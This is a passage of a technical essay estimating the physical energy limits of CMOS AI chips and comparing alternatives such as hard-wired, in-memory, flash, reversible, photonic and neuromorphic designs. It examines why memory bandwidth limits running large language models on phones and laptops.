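One commercial chip runs below 0.5 V, though the low end of the voltage range may not be usable for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Details Its Bitcoin-Mining 'Bonanza Mine' Chips and 3,600-Watt Miner* reports that Intel's mining chip runs at 0.355 V and still reaches 1.35 to 1.6 billion cycles a second. Its 258 identical engines repeat one simple calculation, which makes low voltage easier to manage than in a general-purpose processor. Matrix units are similarly repetitive, so AI chips could plausibly run at about the same voltage.

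There is no such example at 0.1 V. If the usable range is really 0.35 to 0.6 V, the wires need about 3.5 times as much energy at the middle of the range. That roughly halves the estimate, to about 100 times the H100.

The assumptions about wires are also demanding. The middle values of the three ranges imply a third of today's capacitance per metre, a fifth of the length and about a third of the voltage. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, each wire would need about 130 times less energy than it does now. Ho and colleagues found no real reduction in capacitance per metre between 2007 and 2022.

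The 2022 roadmap is much less ambitious. It projects a 38 nm gate pitch, a supply voltage of 0.6 V and no fall in capacitance for 2037. Each is the worst value in Ho and colleagues' range, and together they would reduce the energy per wire by a factor of only 1.7. Physics may allow chips over a hundred times as efficient as today's, but the industry has not published a plan for achieving most of that gain.

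The best values in the ranges can't all occur together. A wire with the lowest capacitance, length and voltage would take 0.0025 aJ to charge, which is less than Landauer's minimum, and its thermal noise of about 0.13 V would exceed the 0.1 V signal. Such cases hardly affect the central estimate, because the transistors still need their own energy, however little the wires use.

### Memory outside the chip

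Ho and colleagues counted the short wires around the arithmetic circuits, but not the energy to fetch data from separate memory chips, which they list as about 5 picojoules per bit. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives a higher figure of around 1,300 picojoules for 64 bits, or about 20 per bit. That 64-bit fetch takes about a thousand times the energy of a 32-bit operation on a 7 nm chip.

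For a language model with one user, this omission matters most. At the estimated limit, the arithmetic for one GLM-5.2 token would take 17 millionths of a joule. Reading 20 GB of weights at 5 picojoules per bit would take 0.8 joules, twice the energy per token available to a phone that draws 4 W and generates ten tokens a second. Even at Rubin's present efficiency, the arithmetic would take only about 0.005 joules.

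The limit on arithmetic matters more for reading long prompts. At Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, the arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt would use about 53 joules, which would take 13 seconds at 4 W. A 20-fold improvement in efficiency would cut the time to under a second.

### Other estimates and objections

Figures from Mamaluy and colleagues allow a rough check on Ho and colleagues' limit of 1.2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per joule. They put the energy used by the circuits for one digital multiply-add at 0.1 picojoules or more, with the most efficient 8-bit designs at the bottom of that range. At 40 aJ per switch, 0.1 picojoules is enough for about 2,500 switches. If each switch, including its share of the wiring, used only 0.4 aJ, the multiply-add would use 0.001 picojoules. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the limit would be 2 × 10^15 operations per joule. The agreement is encouraging,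 but both estimates depend on similar assumptions about how little energy a reliable switch can use.

The energy per switch would have to fall a hundredfold to get there. With the gate capacitance of 64 attofarads that Mamaluy and colleagues calculate, the voltage would have to drop to about 0.08 V. At the 0.355 V of Intel's mining chip, the capacitance would instead have to fall to a twentieth of its present value. Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that a better digital switch will be enough, and they favour circuits that need far fewer switches for each multiplication.

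Researchers have mostly reused the 2023 estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as the upper bound on chip efficiency but warns that other limits may be reached first. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) also accepts a gain of roughly 200-fold for current technology, and adds that chips of another kind might improve about a millionfold before reaching Landauer's limit.

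The millionfold figure assumes about ten erased bits per 8-bit operation, each at the minimum energy, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. It does not account for reliability. At 100 kT per erased bit, the possible improvement falls to roughly 20,000-fold, and even that would require circuits with far fewer switches than any present multiplier.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* is much more pessimistic. It puts the floor for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation and says that present systems are approaching it. But one of its two sources for this, Ho and colleagues, gives a limit of about 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. Rubin already uses only about 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, and the low-voltage NVIDIA test chip that Dally describes uses about 10. So 100 femtojoules can't be a floor for the arithmetic that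 AI models use, though it might make sense for much higher precision or for a whole system including memory.

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for quantising models, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He argued that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully because the one-off gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats are used up. Rubin's 83 per cent gain in 8-bit performance per watt is evidence against the strong form of this claim.

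Dettmers also argued that smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of memory, so a chip with far more arithmetic capacity would spend its time waiting for data. This seems right for a single user's device, and it would hold even if Ho and colleagues' limit were too low. Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied that software leaves present chips vastly underused and that better joint design of software and hardware could bring another tenfold gain, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). That would get more out of each chip but would not change the minimum energy per operation.

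The US government's thousandfold efficiency goal for 2042 is at the top of Ho and colleagues' likely range. Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024) say in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* that no single technology will achieve it. They look to quantum and nature-inspired devices for gains of 100- to 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS excludes most of these devices.

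### When the gains would run out

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038 if efficiency doubled every two years and around 2046 if it doubled every three. The efficiency of NVIDIA's chips at 8-bit arithmetic has doubled about one and a half times in the four years since that release, which is closer to the three-year pace.

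The table starts again from Rubin in 2026 and uses the 8-bit figure of 155-fold as the central estimate. The low and high cases are one standard deviation below and above it.

| Estimate of the limit | Gain left after Rubin | Doubling every 2 years | Every 2.6 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31-fold | 2036 | 2039 | 2041 |
| Voltage never below 0.35 V | 77-fold | 2039 | 2042 | 2045 |
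| Central | 155-fold | 2041 | 2045 | 2048 |
| High | 775-fold | 2045 | 2051 | 2055 |

The 2.6-year column is the most realistic, since it matches the pace of ordinary computers after 2000 and is close to that of recent AI chips. In that column, CMOS gains would end in the 2040s for both middle cases and just before 2040 for the low case.

Changes in the doubling time have made such forecasts wrong before. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that the efficiency trend would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. In its most pessimistic case, where every transistor discards a bit, the gap would close in less than 18 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years instead, closing the same gap would take about 30 years.

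A 40-fold gain by 2040 is possible only if the physical limit is at least 40 times Rubin's efficiency. If the uncertainty about the limit roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in five chance that the limit is too low for a 40-fold gain, and about a one in nine chance that it is too low for a 22-fold gain. If chips can't run below 0.35 V, these chances rise to roughly one in three and one in five.

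The CMOS limit alone therefore probably won't stop the trend until around 2040 or somewhat later. But progress will probably slow before then, because each further saving in voltage or wire length should be harder than the last. A 40-fold gain by 2040 would bring chips within a factor of four of the central estimate of the limit, which would already require far better wires and voltages than the 2022 roadmap expected for 2037.

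## Could a different kind of chip go further?

The CMOS limit applies to arithmetic, but a device with one user spends most of its energy fetching weights from memory. An alternative chip therefore helps a phone or laptop most if it avoids this fetching.

### Chips with one model built in

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, makes a chip that can run only one model. The model's weights are fixed in the chip's wiring at the factory, next to the circuits that multiply by them, so the chip never fetches them from outside. Taalas told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it, but the company keeps the method secret (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026). A separate rewritable memory holds the key-value cache and any small adjustments made to the model later.

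Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Taalas lists an area of 815 mm², close to the largest chip that standard equipment can print. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's co-founder Bajic, gives the speed as 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 from the public chatbot, so the speed is credible. The power figures, about 200 W for a card and 2,500 W for a ten-card server, come only from the company.

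At those figures, HC1 uses about 0.012 joules per token, or 0.015 with its share of the server. Fetching 8 billion 4-bit weights from ordinary memory at 5 picojoules per bit would take about 0.16 joules, before any arithmetic. HC1 does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, the same as an H100's peak at 16 bits and a tenth of Rubin's peak at 4 bits, so its advantage comes from avoiding memory traffic rather than from more efficient arithmetic.

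HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which somewhat lowers the quality of its answers. Bajic says the next generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

### How much silicon a large model would need

HC1 holds just under 10 million parameters per square millimetre. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, arrived at nearly the same density with a different method, which stores each weight in the route a wire takes through the upper metal layers. They designed and simulated a 16-chip version of gpt-oss-120B but did not manufacture it. Scaling each design up to GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters gives:

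| Design | Parameters per chip | Chips for GLM-5.2 | Total silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 (working chip) | 8 billion | 94 | 77,000 mm² |
| Taalas HC2 (planned; same chip area assumed) | 20 billion | 38 | 31,000 mm² |
| Liu and colleagues (simulated) | 7.5 billion | 100 | 83,000 mm² |

A standard 300 mm wafer holds roughly 60 chips of HC1's size before losses to defects, so even the HC2 version would use more than half a wafer. Advanced wafers cost well over $10,000 each. Taalas told The Next Platform that models with trillions of parameters would need a "few tens of chips", but at 20 billion parameters per chip, Kimi K3 would need 140.

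A phone's main chip is about 100 mm², roughly a three-hundredth of the area GLM-5.2 would need on HC2. If density rose another eightfold by 2040, which is optimistic, GLM-5.2 would need about 3,800 mm², or five very large chips. Those could fit in a desktop computer but hardly in a phone. A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 140 mm², which could plausibly fit in a phone.

Hard-wiring also solves only part of the memory problem. In Liu and colleagues' design, the circuits that hold the weights use only a quarter of each chip's 308 W. The on-chip buffer and the connection to external memory, both used mainly for the key-value cache, take almost half. Their figure of 36 tokens per joule for the whole system depends on handling up to 216 conversations at once, so a personal device would produce fewer tokens per joule.

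### The cost of a chip that cannot change its model

Putting a new model on HC1 requires changing two metal layers, and Taalas says it can go from weights to working cards in two months. At that pace, a chip started on the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 would have been ready about when the much stronger GLM-5.3 replaced it. HC1's rewritable memory can hold low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, but nobody has shown that an adapter could improve a model as much as GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2.

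Liu and colleagues estimate that developing their first set of chips would cost $184 million and each later change of weights $44.3 million. A change of weights would cost about $4.40 per device if spread over ten million phones, or $443 if spread over 100,000 desktops. The design cost could therefore be affordable for mass-market devices, but owners would have the same model for as long as they kept the device, often three or four years.

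No consumer product is on the way yet. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to pair its technology with data-centre GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed in November at about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). Taalas had planned to put a frontier model on HC2 this winter. Its published result for a large model, DeepSeek R1, is a simulation (kaitchup, *Taalas HC1*).

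Phones and laptops could plausibly include a small hard-wired model well before 2040, since the chips already work and the remaining questions are mostly commercial. The model would suit tasks that change little, such as transcription or translation, while newer models ran alongside it on ordinary hardware.

### Computing inside digital memory

A chip can also keep a model's weights close to the circuits that do the arithmetic without making them permanent. Data-centre chips from Groq and Cerebras store them in SRAM, fast memory built into the processor. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, compared these and other accelerators with GPUs, measuring power on real hardware where they could. By its specifications, Cerebras's wafer-sized chip needs about half an H100's power for the same peak speed. But it drew more power than the GPUs when idle, and the energy advantage was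 less clear for models that needed several machines. SRAM takes up so much space that a 70-billion-parameter model can need hundreds of chips.

Digital in-memory computing puts small multipliers and adders inside the SRAM array, so data doesn't have to move between the on-chip memory and separate arithmetic units. The results are exact, and the memory doesn't wear out, but *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025) notes that the extra circuits take up area and reduce throughput.

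A 16 nm digital test chip from 2026 reached about 63 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, several times Rubin's 7.6 trillion. The test chip's figure covers only the memory array and excludes the energy used to load the weights. The array holds about 130,000 weights, and at the same density, GLM-5.2 at 4 bits would need 2.7 square metres of silicon. A real device would therefore have to keep reloading the array from ordinary memory, which uses the energy the design was meant to save.

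Phones will very likely have some circuits of this kind by 2040. They would speed up reading prompts but help much less with writing answers.

### Adding with electric currents

Analogue in-memory computing uses the physics of a circuit to do the sums. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage, and by Ohm's law the current through the cell is the product of the two:

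- current through one cell = conductance × voltage
- current along the shared wire = sum of the currents from all its cells

If three cells have conductances of 1, 2 and 3 microsiemens and inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts, their currents are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 microamps. The wire where they meet carries 1.4 microamps, which is the sum of the three products, so the chip does no separate additions. An array with hundreds of rows and columns multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of weights in one step. For negative weights, designers use a second wire and subtract its current.

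The energy savings at circuit level are large. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analogue accelerator that does 128 trillion 8-bit-equivalent operations per joule, compared with 5 trillion for a digital multiplier on a similar 28 nm process at the same voltage. But the rest of the computer is digital, so a converter has to turn each wire's current into a number.

Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, explain why this takes so much energy. If 1,024 products add up on one wire, the largest possible total is 1,024 times the largest product. But positive and negative products mostly cancel, so a typical total grows only with the square root of their number, which is 32. The converter must cover the full range, but the useful signal occupies only a small part of it. Compared with measuring a single product, the converter needs about five more bits to resolve the same detail, and its energy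 use rises exponentially with the number of bits. If each bit doubled the energy, five bits would multiply it by 32.

Noise is the other difficulty. Memory cells vary slightly from one to the next, and their errors add up along with their currents. Newer designs store charge on metal capacitors, which manufacturers can make very precisely. This has largely solved the noise problem, but not the problem with the converters. Chen and colleagues estimate that a system using precise conversion only for the parts of a model that need it would be about seven times as efficient as a digital one at 8 bits, with almost no loss of accuracy. Their estimate comes from modelling rather than measurement and covers only the multiplications by weights. Two of the three researchers work at EnCharge AI, which develops such chips.

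*Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that rescaling the signals inside the array could save at least 1.5 bits of converter resolution. Chen and colleagues warn that analogue rescaling ahead of the converter adds noise, so the real saving may be smaller.

### Weights in flash memory

Flash could hold far more weights than other analogue memories. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, bonded a logic chip to a wafer of 3D flash, the layered memory that phones use for storage. The team, from IBM and the memory maker Micron, compared its measurements with earlier chips. The table combines that comparison with HC1 and adds the silicon that GLM-5.2 would need at each density:

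| Where the weights are | Operations per joule | Weights per mm² | Silicon for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D flash (2026) | 4.2 trillion | 5 million | 0.15 m² |
| NOR flash (2022) | 5.2 trillion | 420,000 | 1.8 m² |
| Phase-change memory (2023) | 20 trillion | 68,000 | 11 m² |
| Resistive memory (2025) | 20.7 trillion | 4,000 | 190 m² |
| Digital SRAM, 8-bit weights (2026) | 62.8 trillion | 140,000 | 5.4 m² |
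| Fixed wiring, HC1 (2026) | 1.4 trillion (whole card) | 10 million | 0.08 m² |

Except for HC1, the efficiency figures cover only the memory arrays and the circuits around them. Several of the arrays were on research chips made with old processes, and their designers were not trying to fit as many weights as possible. Still, none of the efficient arrays comes close to holding a large model.

The flash chip's 4.2 trillion operations per joule is lower than Rubin's peak, but it includes the energy used to access the weights. At that efficiency, GLM-5.2's multiplications for one token would use about 0.02 joules, well within a phone's budget of 0.4 joules. Reading the weights from ordinary memory would use twice the phone's budget.

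The flash cells also take up only a twentieth of the 5 mm² the design needs, and converters and other logic occupy the rest. If engineers could shrink that logic to the size of the flash, GLM-5.2 would fit in about 7,500 mm². The team tested 48 layers of cells, but commercial flash already has more than 200. Using four times as many layers as the team did would bring the area below 2,000 mm². That is still the area of about 20 phone chips, but flash makers routinely stack many chips in one package.

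The chip's accuracy on a model as large as GLM-5.2 is unknown. Its errors were equivalent to rounding the weights to between 3 and 4 bits. Narayanan and colleagues ran an image classifier with 11 million weights, about 70,000 times fewer than GLM-5.2 has. It scored 95.96 per cent on an easy test and 76.57 per cent on a harder one, compared with 96.39 and 79.8 per cent in software. Errors might build up more in a language model, which has more layers and uses its own output as input.

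Flash's big advantage over fixed wiring is that the owner could load a new model, though slowly. A consumer product that runs a small model this way by 2040 is plausible. One that holds several hundred billion parameters is very unlikely, although the involvement of a large flash manufacturer improves the odds.

### Reversible logic

An ordinary chip wastes the energy it puts into each wire. To store a 1, a transistor connects the wire to the power supply, and charge flows in. Half the energy turns to heat in the transistor. The other half stays on the wire until the circuit switches back to 0 and drains the charge to ground, which turns that energy to heat too.

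Reversible, or adiabatic, logic raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage nearly keeps up with it. The voltage across the transistor stays small, and so does the heat. The circuit later lowers the supply just as gradually, and the charge flows back. A resonator, the electrical equivalent of a pendulum, can hold the returned energy for the next cycle. For a slow ramp:

- heat per ramp, compared with ordinary switching ≈ 2 × RC ÷ ramp time

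RC is the wire's natural charging time, set by its resistance and capacitance. A ramp 20 times as long as RC cuts the heat to a tenth, and one 200 times as long cuts it to a hundredth. Each further saving takes proportionally more time, so matching an ordinary chip's speed takes many more circuits. Transistors also leak current throughout the longer ramp.

The logic also has to change. A circuit can recover its charge smoothly only if it still has the information about where the charge is, so it has to keep intermediate results instead of overwriting them, then undo the calculation step by step. This adds transistors, but because the circuit avoids erasing bits, it has no fixed Landauer minimum.

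Vaire Computing, a start-up, tested a 22 nm chip called Ice River in 2025. The company says the chip used an on-chip resonator to recover part of the energy from its test circuits. The saving was at most about twofold, and it applied only to those circuits, not to a complete processor. Vaire has spoken of a 4,000-fold gain in ten to fifteen years.

The resonator is a serious obstacle because, if it loses a tenth of its energy in each cycle, the whole chip is limited to roughly a tenfold energy saving. Specialised reversible chips could be on sale by 2040, but they would save energy on arithmetic, and a phone uses little of its energy for arithmetic when it generates an answer. They would help the phone process long prompts if it had room for the extra circuits.

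### Photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic chips

Photonic chips multiply by changing the strength of light beams and add by collecting several beams at one detector. This saves most of the energy that electrical wires use. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the company Lightmatter reported a processor that ran ordinary neural networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 W, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule for the processor package. That is a little over half the H100's peak. Converting between light and electronics takes much of the power, and optical parts are hundreds of times larger than transistors because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light. The weights still come from electronic memory. Data centres are starting to use light to link chips, but a photonic processor in a phone by 2040 is very unlikely.

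Superconducting chips carry current without resistance and compute with tiny magnetic pulses, which removes nearly all the switching and wiring losses. A group at Yokohama National University reported a small working processor in 2020 and estimated that its circuits were about 80 times as efficient as ordinary ones, even counting the energy used by a large, efficient refrigerator. The circuits work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, thermodynamics dictates that removing each watt of heat takes at least 74 W, and small coolers need thousands. A small cooler is also bigger than a desktop computer and draws several kilowatts even if the chip uses very little power. Superconducting memory is far too bulky for a large model. These chips might be used in data centres by 2040, but they won't be in consumer devices.

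Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which stay silent until they have a signal to send. They keep memory beside each artificial neuron and save the energy that other chips use to multiply by zero. They work at room temperature and can be made small enough for a phone. The results for language are modest so far. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a specially designed 370-million-parameter model on Intel's Loihi 2 research chip and reported that it used about half the energy of a conventional model on a small GPU. Standard language models gain less because most of their neurons stay active. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that immature software holds back every alternative to the GPU more than the hardware does. Phones will probably use neuromorphic circuits for listening and sensing by 2040, but running a large language model on them would also require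 new kinds of models.

### The brain as evidence

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is less than a busy laptop uses but several times what a phone can sustain. This shows that general intelligence is physically possible at that power. Estimates of how much computing the brain does differ enormously, so it is unclear how much more efficient it is than present chips.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed several ways to estimate how much computation it would take to match the brain's abilities. Estimates based on the signals that pass between neurons mostly fell between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10^21. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had earlier estimated that a detailed simulation of the brain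 would need 10^18 to 10^25, depending on how much of the biology it copied. Simulating a brain is harder than matching its abilities, so the lower range is more relevant here.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 W | Compared with Rubin at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.5 trillion | a thirtieth |
| 10^15 | 50 trillion | about 3 times |
| 10^17 | 5,000 trillion | about 330 times |
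| 10^21 | 50 million trillion | about 3 million times |

On the middle estimate, the brain's arithmetic is only a few times as efficient as the best current chip's. If the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, it is about as efficient as the estimated limit for CMOS.

The brain's advantage is much clearer in memory. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one both stores a strength and applies it to passing signals. A computer would need 50 terabytes of ordinary memory to store 100 trillion 4-bit weights, and reading them all once a second at 5 picojoules per bit would take 2,000 W. The brain uses a hundredth of that power, partly because its neurons signal slowly and it never moves its weights, which supports the case for computing inside memory.

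The brain's example is little help in predicting when engineers could do the same. Brains grow their connections in three dimensions, while factories print chips in flat layers, and nobody knows how to run a trained language model on anything like living tissue. Progress with artificial synapses has also been slow. In 2008, researchers at HP described a resistive memory cell called the memristor, and others soon proposed using it as an electronic synapse. The 2025 resistive-memory chip in the earlier table holds about 65,000 weights.

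## Why is memory the tighter limit on a small device?

In 2040, phones and laptops will probably still read a large model's weights from separate memory chips for every token, because chips that hold the weights next to their arithmetic circuits are unlikely to reach these devices by then. Reading the weights this way takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Memory capacity on phones and laptops has also grown slowly.

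### The energy cost of one token

For GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, the energy for one token has two main parts:

- reading the weights: 20 GB × 8 bits per byte × 5 picojoules per bit = 0.8 joules
- arithmetic at the H100's efficiency: 8 × 10^10 operations ÷ 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule = 0.06 joules

Generating ten tokens a second therefore takes about 9 W, roughly twice what a phone can sustain. If the arithmetic took no energy, the phone would still need 8 W.

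The figure of 5 picojoules per bit is rough, and published estimates vary widely. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on quantisation, uses 3.7 picojoules and calculates that an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 0.144 joules per token. By its formula, arithmetic accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of that energy, because the paper assumes a very efficient research chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips with permanent weights, uses about 20 picojoules for LPDDR5, a low-power memory common in phones.

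Micron's *Low-Power (LP) Memory in the Data Center* reports tests of LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5 used in current phones and many laptops. In an NVIDIA server, this memory used 19.9 W while moving 293 GB a second, or 8.5 picojoules per bit. The test included both reads and writes, and the power figure was estimated with NVIDIA's model of the memory rather than measured. DDR5, the usual memory in desktop PCs, used about 50 picojoules per bit in another server.

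| Figure | Picojoules per bit | Energy to read 20 GB | Power for reading at ten tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Any-Rate* | 3.7 | 0.6 J | 6 W |
| Rough figure used above | 5 | 0.8 J | 8 W |
| Micron, LPDDR5X | 8.5 | 1.4 J | 14 W |
| *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* | 20 | 3.2 J | 32 W |
| Micron, DDR5 | 50 | 8 J | 80 W |

The 20-picojoule figure looks too high for a current phone. At that rate, reading memory at the full 80 GB/s would take about 13 W, but *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that whole phones draw at most 8 to 10 W while running models of up to 3 billion parameters. The figure is more likely between 4 and 9 picojoules, so 5 may be slightly optimistic.

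Even at 5 picojoules per bit, a phone that read its memory at full speed would spend 3.2 W doing so, which is most of the power it can sustain. Faster memory would therefore help a phone only if it also used less energy per bit. A laptop can sustain more power. At 60 W it could supply the energy for about 70 GLM-5.2 tokens a second, but the M5 Max's bandwidth would limit it to about 30.

### Why data centres use less energy per token

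A data centre can avoid most of this cost by batching, because one reading of the weights then serves many users. In *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, Ege Erdil works through an example with a 1.6-trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits. Its weights take up 1.6 TB, so it needs at least 20 H100s with 80 GB each. If every token uses all the weights, one token for one user takes:

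- arithmetic: 3.2 trillion operations ÷ (20 chips × 3,000 trillion operations a second) ≈ 0.05 milliseconds
- reading: 1.6 TB ÷ (20 chips × 3 TB a second) ≈ 27 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits are busy for only 0.2 per cent of the time. Erdil uses a speed for the H100 that is about 50 per cent above its rated speed for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, but correcting this would raise the busy share only to 0.3 per cent.

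With 100 users, the chips read each weight once and use it 100 times, so the arithmetic circuits are busy up to 20 per cent of the time. Keeping them reasonably busy takes about 1,000 simultaneous users. If each customer used the service for ten minutes a day, the company would need about 144,000 customers, and Erdil suggests that a reliable service might need closer to a million.

Sharing works less well for a mixture of experts, because different users' tokens are routed to different experts. The table shows the estimated effect for GLM-5.2, assuming that tokens are routed to experts independently and evenly and reading takes 5 picojoules per bit.

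| Requests served together | Weights read in one pass | Weights read per token | Energy per token, with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 GB | 20 GB | 0.86 J |
| 10 | 107 GB | 10.7 GB | 0.49 J |
| 100 | 356 GB | 3.6 GB | 0.20 J |
| 1,000 | 371 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.07 J |

A hundred users together need nearly every expert, so the chips read almost the whole model in each pass, and further users add hardly any reading. At 1,000 users, each token takes a twelfth of the energy it takes with one user, and most of that energy is used for arithmetic.

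The chips still have to read each user's key-value cache separately. With 100,000 tokens of context, this adds about 0.2 GB of reads per generated token for GLM-5.2, half as much again as the weights at the largest batch size. Large batches also make each user wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off and calculates the fastest speed a provider can offer at each cost per token.

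One person can batch a little by running several agents at once. Ten agents on a phone would need 0.49 joules per token instead of 0.86, but with 4 W shared among them, each would write less than one token a second. A desktop with more power could make better use of batching.

Erdil estimates that someone running a large model alone might pay a thousand times what a shared service costs. That assumes the person uses data-centre chips, which have far more arithmetic capacity than one user needs. Running GLM-5.2 takes only about four operations for each byte read from memory, so a personal computer could use a cheap processor with a lot of fast memory. Manufacturers have not moved far toward this design. At its advertised speed, the DGX Spark can do about 3,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

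### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding gives a single user some of the benefit of batching, because the main model checks several guesses from a small draft model in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake, which it replaces with its own token. The standard version doesn't change the quality of the answer.

If each guess has the same chance *a* of being right, and the draft model guesses *k* tokens ahead, the average gain is:

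- tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses that are each right 80 per cent of the time, a pass produces 3.4 tokens on average. For a dense model such as Qwen3.8 27B, the device reads the same 13.5 GB in each pass however many tokens it checks, so the reading per token falls from 13.5 GB to 4 GB. At 4 W and the H100's arithmetic efficiency, this would raise a phone's power-limited speed from about 7 tokens a second to 18, before accounting for the energy the draft model uses. The main model does about 50 per cent more arithmetic per accepted token, but the device still uses less energy overall because most of its energy goes on reading.

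GLM-5.2 benefits much less. If each token chose its experts independently, the device would read 62 GB in one pass with the same four guesses, or about 18 GB for each accepted token. That is only 8 per cent less than without guessing. Neighbouring tokens may share more experts than this assumes, which would increase the saving. *LP-Spec* (2025) combines speculative decoding with phone memory that does some of the arithmetic itself.

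Speculative decoding therefore makes dense models more attractive for phones, because it reduces the main advantage of a mixture of experts.

### Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic

Engineers have worried about the gap between processor and memory speeds since at least 1995, when William Wulf and Sally McKee called it the memory wall. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, peak computing speed grew about 60,000-fold over two decades, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold. Some of the gain in computing speed came from shorter number formats, so the gap is smaller when speeds are compared in the same format.

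Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 accelerators found a smaller difference for a fixed number format. Arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and bandwidth every 4.1. Memory grew somewhat faster in a larger set of graphics chips.

Accelerator memory has improved much faster since then. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* lists the H100 with 80 GB of memory and 3.4 TB/s of bandwidth, and the GB300 with 288 GB and 8 TB/s. *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Kampman, 2026) lists Rubin with 288 GB and 22 TB/s. NVIDIA later lowered Rubin's bandwidth to 19.2 TB/s, according to *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

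| Record | Arithmetic speed doubled every | Bandwidth doubled every | Capacity doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware over two decades, mixed formats | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | |
| General graphics chips, 2006 to 2021 | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 47 accelerators, 2010 to 2023 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022 to 2026, 8-bit | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

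The recent growth in memory bandwidth is a poor guide to phones, because NVIDIA achieved it with more power and with HBM, an expensive memory made of stacked chips placed beside the processor. Rubin has 5.6 times the H100's bandwidth but 3.3 times its rated power, so bandwidth per watt for the whole chip rose only 1.7-fold in four years, while 8-bit arithmetic per watt rose 2.7-fold.

Memory cells have also become hard to shrink. Ordinary memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and a smaller capacitor holds less charge. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) says that DRAM density once grew about a hundredfold per decade, doubling every 18 months, but only doubled over the last decade. If that slow pace continues, most of the growth in a device's memory will have to come from more silicon, which costs more and takes up space.

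Bandwidth now matters enough in data centres that Epoch AI has changed how it compares chips. In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

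Epoch AI separately estimated that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. One estimate counts capacity and the other counts shipments, but growth in the ability to run agents looks much closer to growth in bandwidth than to growth in arithmetic. Part of the improvement comes from better links between chips, which would not help a phone.

### Memory in phones and laptops

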